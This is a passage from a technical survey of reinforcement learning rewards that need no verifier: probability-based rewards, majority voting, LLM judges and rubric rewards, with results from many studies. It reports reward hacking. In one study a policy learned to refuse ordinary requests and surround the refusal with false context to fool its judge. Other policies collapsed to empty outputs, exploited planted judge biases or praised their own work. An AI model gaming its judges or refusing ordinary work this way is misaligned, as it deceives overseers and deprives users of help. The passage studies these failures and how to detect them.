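because every term except the one for $y^*$ is zero. Suppose that after a certain trace the policy would write the reference answer 30 per cent of the time. The verifier returns 1 in about three draws out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average update is the same, but VeriFree's updates vary less because they don't depend on which answer the policy happens to draw.

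The update has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[ R(z) \left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) \right) \right]$$

The term with $z$ alone makes good traces more probable. The term with $y^*$ is supervised learning on the reference answer, weighted by the reward. Zhou and colleagues illustrate why the weight matters with a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, train the model at full weight to write 6 after this trace, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this update little weight because 6 is improbable after such a trace. When Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with JEPO on questions from the web, its reasoning shrank to almost nothing and it performed worse than before the training.

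The VeriFree paper used about 61,000 web questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. It compared the method with training that used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model to check whether the policy's answer meant the same as the reference. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large sets of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects.

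| Benchmark and Qwen3 model | Untrained | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA, 1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA, 4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA, 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier model. Its gains over the untrained models are harder to interpret, because part of them may come from learning to answer in the required form. Another untrained model, OctoThinker-3B, scored 5.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, below the score expected from guessing among ten options, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this to poor instruction-following. The gains also varied by subject, with the 8B model improving by 10.3 points in mathematics, 5.9 in law and 3.9 in health. Since every question was multiple choice, the scores don't show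 whether the model gives better legal or medical advice in its own words.

### Right answers in other words

The equivalence with a verifier no longer holds when a right answer can be worded in several ways. In one of Zhou and colleagues' training examples, the policy answered "Cepheid variables" and the reference was "cepheid variable stars". An exact-match verifier would reject that answer, and VeriFree's reward doesn't count the probability the policy assigns to it.

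This can mislead training. Suppose the reference answer to a medical question is "heart attack". After trace A, which reasons well, the policy writes "myocardial infarction" (the technical name for a heart attack) 85 per cent of the time, "heart attack" 10 per cent, and something wrong 5 per cent. After trace B, which is muddled, it writes "heart attack" 30 per cent of the time and "heart failure", which is wrong, 70 per cent. Trace A leads to a right answer 95 per cent of the time and trace B only 30 per cent, but VeriFree gives A a reward of 0.10 and B a reward of 0.30. It then subtracts the average reward of the other traces in the group from each trace's reward. With only these two traces, A's advantage is −0.20 and B's is +0.20, so training makes the better trace less probable.

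Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact match. The policy may gradually pick up the reference's wording from the supervised part of the update, which would reduce the harm from false negatives. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent right answers to a set of mathematics problems and found only a slight improvement. But answers in mathematics differ mostly in notation, so the test may understate the harm in fields where people answer in prose.

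### Averaging over the tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the probability of the whole reference with the average probability of its tokens:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and the policy predicts each token given the earlier ones. In an example from Yu and colleagues, two traces give a three-token reference the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so a small difference in one token's probability makes one reward five times the other, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. When they trained with the product instead of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require applying theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 per cent.

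Some reference answers are easy to guess without any reasoning, so Yu and colleagues compute the same average with the reasoning trace removed, subtract it from the original average, and set any negative result to zero. The reward then measures how much the trace helped. Without this step, accuracy on TheoremQA was 2.7 points lower.

Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem of paraphrases. In the medical example, the policy gives "heart" a probability of 0.10 after trace A, and "attack" is then almost certain, so the average is about 0.55. After trace B, "heart" is certain and "attack" has a probability of 0.30, so the average is 0.65. Averaging narrows the gap, but the worse trace still gets the higher reward. Subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change the order. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that probability rewards under-reward correct paraphrases.

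On ordinary outputs, the RLPR score separates right answers from wrong ones well. Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions, then calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a random right response above a random wrong one. Ties count as half, so random scoring gets 0.5. A rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put the RLPR score's AUC at about 0.90. The responses came from an existing model, so these figures don't show how well the score works after a policy has trained against it.

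The gains in training were smaller than one might expect from the AUC figures. Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, with no limit on the length of the reference. RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four general benchmarks from 44.9 to 56.1, compared with 54.7 for training on the same questions with a rule that checked the answers. RLPR's lead over the rule was also 1.4 points for a Gemma model, and it was 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

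When Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree, it scored 52.6 on the same four benchmarks. This doesn't settle which method is better. They found that VeriFree's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different scores in papers that grade final answers differently.

### The majority answer as the key

Many questions have no reference answer, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote among the policy's own answers instead. The policy answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the test questions with the answers removed.

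Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its progress was close to that of a model trained on the true answers. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination may distort Qwen2.5-Math's results on both benchmarks. Nearly all the other models Zuo and colleagues tried also improved on both. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent on AIME and from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7.

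At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. A wrong answer should receive 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of the total, so most wrong answers correctly received 0.

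Most of the rewards can be right even when they train the policy towards a wrong answer. The 92 per cent is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, although Zuo and colleagues treat it as a main reason why the method works. Suppose that 10 of the 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 4 are right, and the other 50 are wrong and all different. The vote picks the wrong number. The 50 scattered answers correctly get 0, so 78 per cent of the rewards are right. But every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and the right answers get 0. For this question, Youden's index $J$ is −1/6, and training pushes the policy towards the most common wrong answer.

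The improvement must therefore come from questions where the vote is right, or from learning on one question that helps with another. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found an example of the latter in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained a small Qwen model on single problems for which its most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and it went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

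That experiment used a reward based on confidence, which needs no vote. One version is the negative average entropy of the output:

$$r(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and low when it puts most of it on one. The reward is therefore highest when the policy puts all its probability on a single token at every step.

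### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

He and colleagues show that votes and confidence rewards do the same thing, which is to strengthen whatever the policy already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. If the label stays fixed, the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty gives the majority answer with probability

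$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer's probability rises from 40 to 64 per cent, and repeating the calculation from each new policy raises it to 83 and then 93 per cent. Each real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula has no term for whether the majority answer is right. In a test on 25 separate problems, training on a confidence reward changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

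In a larger test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it matched or beat a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one such run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. He and colleagues tuned the settings of five rewards, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

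The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, because an output's probability shrinks with each added word. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition, because repeated text makes the next word easy to predict. In each case, the reward had errors the policy could exploit, and it found outputs that scored well without being right.

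Collapse is less likely with small datasets. He et al. found that training on a few problems changes the policy locally and can avoid collapse even when all the initial majority answers are wrong. This would explain why Zuo et al. saw steady gains on their benchmarks, the largest of which has 500 questions.

Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows each problem separately and describes a period in which the right answer loses its majority, after which the reward favours a wrong answer. In results pooled over three models, Gupta and Joshi report that the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and newly learned only 0.7 per cent, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. Average accuracy can rise because a model that used to solve a problem half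 the time may now solve it every time.

### What a little outside checking restores

Majority voting can't detect when most of the votes are wrong, so the correction has to come from outside the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe several attempts, including JURY-RL, which accepts the majority answer as the label only after checking it with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers, and two other models also came close to their results with true answers. Lean has to check only one candidate per question because the policy proposes the answer. The check is imperfect because a program must first translate the answer into a formal statement, and only 84.5 per cent of the answers the system accepts are right.

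Wang and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, found that obtaining true answers for a fifth of the training problems prevented collapse when they targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Where labelling takes an expert's time, the choice of problems may therefore matter as much as the number.

Even an unreliable outside check can help if it only changes how much each answer counts in the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to give some answers more weight. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers the tool accepted were right, but the weighted vote beat a plain majority in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the tool rejected made results worse.

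### How far these rewards reach

VeriFree and RLPR can extend training to any field with many questions that have short, settled answers. This includes much of what students learn in law or medicine, but less of what lawyers and doctors do. Zhou and colleagues had similar results when they added questions with longer references. But if the policy gave each of the 200 tokens in a full page of advice a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole page would be about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. RLPR's average would still be 0.8, but much of it would reflect how predictable each word is from the previous ones, rather than whether the advice is sound.

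Majority voting also needs a way to decide when two answers are the same. He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for this. One method they describe groups free-form answers by meaning and rewards each according to the size of its group. Suppose a model writes 16 answers about how a city should reduce traffic, and 12 recommend a congestion charge. Each of those 12 earns 12/16, or 0.75, and no other answer can earn more than 0.25. Training would teach the model to recommend the charge more often, whether or not it suits the city.

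*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the related objection that voting discards good minority answers when a problem has several valid solutions. Questions of taste and public policy usually have several valid answers, and they have no short reference answer that could replace the vote. The most common version of a short story is likely to be the least original, so rewarding agreement would favour stories that editors have already seen many times.

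## A language model as judge of open-ended writing

A short story or a letter of condolence has no answer key, so developers who train a policy on such requests usually have another language model grade the responses. The grader can be a reward model, which returns only a number, or an LLM judge, which reads grading instructions and writes out a verdict. The reward is a judgement in both cases, so researchers need a second judgement to find out whether training improved the responses. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how independent the second judgement is of the first.

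### Why true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be trained against a learned reward model before it starts to get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward and the smaller model's score as the proxy.

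They measured a policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which is the quantity that a KL penalty limits. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone, and a policy that moves further is worse than it was before training. The proxy score keeps rising all the while.

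Random errors in the reward model explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold score. Selecting for the proxy produces half the improvement that the proxy score shows, but it never makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may score length, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

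Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which raises the peak and moves it further out. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

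*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences served as the gold standard. Correcting for length did not remove the fall in the curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. No policy can then gain more than

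$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling. Data raises it very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm, roughly, and so lifts the ceiling by about 40 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

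All three studies treat a model's opinion as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve does not account for any gap between the labels and what people want. They also thought the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curve might not hold for stronger policies that could.

### Training against judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores would prevent the fall. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then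 trained with GRPO, using a reward that increased as their scores got closer to the gold judge's.

The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which trained for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new requests. The table shows each training judge's agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies. The rubrics in the second row are lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request.

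| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fall after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fall after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO only | 85.10 | Fall after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO only | 85.99 | Fall after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gold judge, then GRPO | 85.94 | Rise to a high level |
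| 8B, reasoning imitated from gold judge, then GRPO | 89.34 | Rise to a high level |

Policies trained against judges without reasoning followed the pattern seen in 2022. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let gold scores peak higher, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained against the last two judges in the table improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose sharply. Agreement with the gold judge does not explain why these judges did better. The 4B judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge less than the 14B judge with rubrics did, and its agreement was less than one point higher than that of the 4B judge trained by GRPO alone, so a test on a fixed set of responses would not have identified it as a better judge.

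Liu and colleagues then read what the best-scoring Llama policy had written. It had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround the refusal with false context that made it look correct to a judge. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits of successful people, it wrote none, and the gold judge still gave the response 9 out of 9. The same strategy appeared throughout the hundred or so outputs they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this strategy did not stop it from working.

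The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline system. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 89.6 per cent of creative-writing comparisons. Of the other models Liu and colleagues list, only OpenAI's o3 did better, with 92.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2 and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are not creative, the policy scored 39.1.

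GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output 89.6 per cent of the time. This would be evidence of good writing only if GPT-4.1 reliably rejected responses that don't attempt the task. The benchmark was less independent of training than it looked. It used different requests, a different judge and comparisons instead of scores, but OpenAI made both judges, and both accepted the same kind of false context. No human readers graded the results. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

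This result occurred only when the small judge imitated the gold judge's reasoning. The small judge may therefore have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that both overrated the same writing. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

Researchers often look for reward hacking by grading each response twice. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores shows only that one judge is more lenient, while a gap that widens during training is the sign of hacking. This check would have caught the policies whose gold scores fell, but it could have missed the Llama policy, whose scores from both judges rose together. *Rubric Dropout* cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. Adding more judges has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite a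 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

### Empty outputs and planted biases

Some policies learn much cruder ways to satisfy a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a language model marked mathematics answers as right or wrong. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and this behaviour was established within about 170 steps. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. They also measured how often judges accept responses with no real content. The average was 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

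Li and colleagues retrained their judge on examples that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses of this kind across two datasets, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time. In mathematics, the researchers could see at once that the policy had stopped giving right answers, but someone has to read the outputs to notice a similar failure in stories or advice.

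*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, which is easier to overlook, in policies trained against safety judges. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, a Llama policy's answers fell from an average of 444 tokens before training to 183 after one run and 283 after another. Adding a reward for helpfulness limited the drop, to 316 and 307 tokens. A shorter answer presumably contains less that a safety judge could mark as unsafe, whether or not it still helps the user. In another run, which used GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward, the safety score dropped to 0.429 shortly after step 100. The cause could be the verdicts, the random seed or both, so a single collapsed run is weak evidence against a judge.

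To study the process under control, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The term $\epsilon$ is random error, and $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering responses. Nobody can observe $B$ separately from true quality in a real judge, so Gupta and Joshi planted known biases and recorded when policies began to exploit them. They report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A policy can therefore look sound simply because training stopped early. The Llama policy of Liu and colleagues needed more steps than any of these. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, an automated auditor with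 no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

One bias that policies exploit is a judge's tendency to reward self-praise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, notes that a policy can raise its score by praising its own prediction. Its training method hides the policy's reasoning from the judge and bases part of the reward on a rule that no judge can influence, though fewer such rules are available for writing.

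It is hard to say how accurate a judge must be for training to help. Yan and colleagues' thresholds of 81 per cent for harm and 92 per cent for improvement come from *VerifyBench* (2025), where the judges had a reference answer. Open-ended writing has no reference answer, so the same thresholds may not apply. Liu and colleagues' results add to the doubt, because judges with almost the same agreement led to very different policies.

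### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

Several groups have tried to make judges more useful by changing the judging task. If a judge gives five of the eight stories in a group a 7, GRPO treats those five as equally good, even if one is better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures such ties as the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same reward. It reserves a stronger external model, GPT-OSS-120B, for the final evaluation, but one of its training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family, so the two may share weaknesses.

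Liu and colleagues reduced ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60 per cent probability to a score of 7 and 40 per cent to 8, the result is 7.4. They also tried a pairwise judge, which reads two responses and picks the better one. Each response's reward is then the share of the others in its group that it beats, so a story that wins five of seven comparisons earns about 0.71.

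*UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparison suits creative writing because people find it more natural to say which of two stories is better than to give one a mark. It also argues that comparison reduces reward hacking, such as padding a response. The evidence for the second claim is mixed at best. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy against a pairwise judge that did not reason, the policy hacked it severely. A policy trained against a reasoning judge scored 90.8 per cent on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2 per cent on its hard prompts, about level with o3, but it also misled the judge, by misstating the task in ways that made the rival response look incomplete. Comparisons can also be unstable. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a judge saw the true outcome and chose which of two predictions was closer to it, but training was slow because the judge's choice was inconsistent when both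 were plausible.

Comparing responses also takes more computation than scoring them separately. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so careful designs include every pair in both orders. Eight responses then need 56 judgements instead of 8. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues describe a way to reduce this to 14, by picking one response at random and comparing the other seven only with that one. Liu and colleagues found that training against a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training against one that scored each response separately.

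Language models vary in how well they recognise good fiction. *LitBench* (2025) tested them as judges on 2,500 pairs of stories posted to a writing forum on Reddit. Small and open-weight judges did badly. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was less accurate than small reward models trained on 43,000 other pairs. Human readers also evaluated machine-written stories, and their judgements confirmed that a reward model that did well on the test could pick out the better ones. This was an independent check of the model's ability to choose among existing stories, which is easier than staying accurate while a policy trains against its score.

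*Writing-RL* (2025), which trained models to write long texts, first compared candidate judges with human raters. It chose Alibaba's qwen-plus, which had an agreement of 0.75 with the raters and cost far less than GPT-4o. It avoided GPT models as training judges because common benchmarks use GPT and Claude models to grade the final results. This keeps a policy from being graded by the judge that trained it, although the Arena-Hard results show that a weakness can carry over from one judge to another.

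### Reference responses and trained judges

A judge can also work from an example of a good response. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight judges a response written by GPT-4o, with instructions on how to use it, and asked them to choose between two others. Across five datasets labelled by people, the judges' choices matched the human preference 79.1 per cent of the time. Without a reference, they matched it 72.3 per cent of the time with a standard prompt and 73.7 per cent with the researchers' own prompt, so most of the improvement came from the reference. Agreement between pairs of judges also rose, from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent.

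Shi and colleagues first trained two models, based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to copy responses from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged pairs of its own responses, using the DeepSeek response as a reference, and was trained on its preferences with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. On average, this second stage added 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain did not depend on the references, since judging without them gave scores only 5.3 and 3.6 points lower.

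Human labels support the study's claim that references make judges more accurate. Its claim that references also produce better policies rests on two benchmarks graded by language models, which could favour responses that resemble DeepSeek's for reasons that have little to do with quality.

A third approach is to train the judge by reinforcement learning. This is possible even when the task has no verifier, because a program can check whether the judge's score matches a label from a stronger model. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge this way, mainly on mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a rule to check. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from the small policy they planned to improve later, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each response right or wrong. The judge reasoned about a response, gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if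 the verdict matched the label.

They then trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, using either such judges or a conventional reward model, which returns a number without reasoning. After training on hard-to-verify problems without reference answers, the policy averaged 43.4 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with the trained judge and 36.0 with the reward model. With reference answers, it averaged 43.2 with the judge and 35.7 with a rule-based verifier. On problems that a rule could check, the judge's advantage over the verifier shrank to 1.3 points.

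The judge had to be much more capable than the policy and had to be trained on that policy's own responses. A judge that met both conditions was a better source of reward than GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had supplied the labels. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation for the fall in true reward, since a judge trained on a policy's typical mistakes is less likely to encounter unfamiliar ones. But the policy keeps changing during training, and the judge was trained only on its early responses.

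The method also did better than the conventional reward model on open-ended requests. The win rate rose from 47.2 to 49.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, from 6.0 to 8.4 per cent on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, and from 8.5 to 14.7 per cent on its creative-writing prompts. The mathematics scores are firmer evidence because they count correct answers, whereas a policy that had stopped doing its task won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on the same benchmark that produced the creative-writing score.

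## Rubrics for medical and scientific answers

When a judge gives a medical answer 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show what the answer got right or left out. A rubric divides the judgement into weighted criteria for one question, and a judge marks each as met or not met. An expert can decide in advance what a good answer needs, much as people write an answer key before training a model on mathematics. But a language model still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and the rubric may leave out something important.

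### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose a user asks how to treat a hand scalded by boiling water, and a nurse writes four criteria for grading the answer. The judge marks each criterion 1 if it describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the burn under running water for 20 minutes | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +3 | 0 | 1 |
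| Recommends covering the burn with a clean, non-stick dressing | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends putting ice or butter on the burn | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The last weight is negative because the criterion describes a mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

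Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's mark. An answer earns credit for each good feature it has and each listed mistake it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Answer A earns (5 + 0 + 2 + 0)/14, or 0.50. Answer B earns (5 + 3 + 0 + 4)/14, or about 0.86.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead subtracts the weight of each mistake and divides by the positive weights only. A earns (7 − 4)/10, or 0.30, and B earns 0.80. Standard GRPO produces the same advantages from either reward, because multiplying the second reward by 10/14 and adding 4/14 gives the first for this question, and GRPO cancels any scaling and shift applied to the whole group.

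In both versions, good features can make up for a dangerous mistake. Under the first formula, an answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends ice earns 10/14, or 0.71, while a safe answer that recommends only cooling earns 9/14, or 0.64. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) lists partial credit for confidently wrong answers among the predictable failures of rubric rewards.

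### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested this kind of reward on medical and scientific questions, assembling about 20,000 in each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, using a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so no weight had to be negative.

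*Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better. The paper also trained baselines on ratings the judge gave without a rubric, either with or without a reference answer, and on one generic rubric for every question. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones because it missed what each question required.

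The main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over training on direct ratings without a rubric. A relative gain of 31 per cent would raise a score of 20 to about 26. In July 2025, they had reported a HealthBench figure of 28 per cent, measured on 1,000 of the conversations.

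A separate experiment gives the scores themselves. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating by the judge | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
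| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Writing the rubrics without expert reference answers lowered the policy's score by 3.9 points, leaving it only slightly above that of a policy trained on ratings that used the reference answers directly. But rubrics helped more when reference answers were missing. They added 8.1 points over direct ratings when neither method had a reference, compared with 4.2 when both did.

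The choice of model to write the rubrics mattered less. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 31.9. The weights did not seem to help, since removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble anticipating the serious mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes may be too vague to discourage them.

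GPT-4o-mini both trained these policies and graded their HealthBench answers, so HealthBench is not a fully independent test of them. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so its scores tend to reward what policies learn from rubric training. GPQA-Diamond is more independent because its questions have known answers, and the gain on it was much smaller.

### When the judge gives credit wrongly

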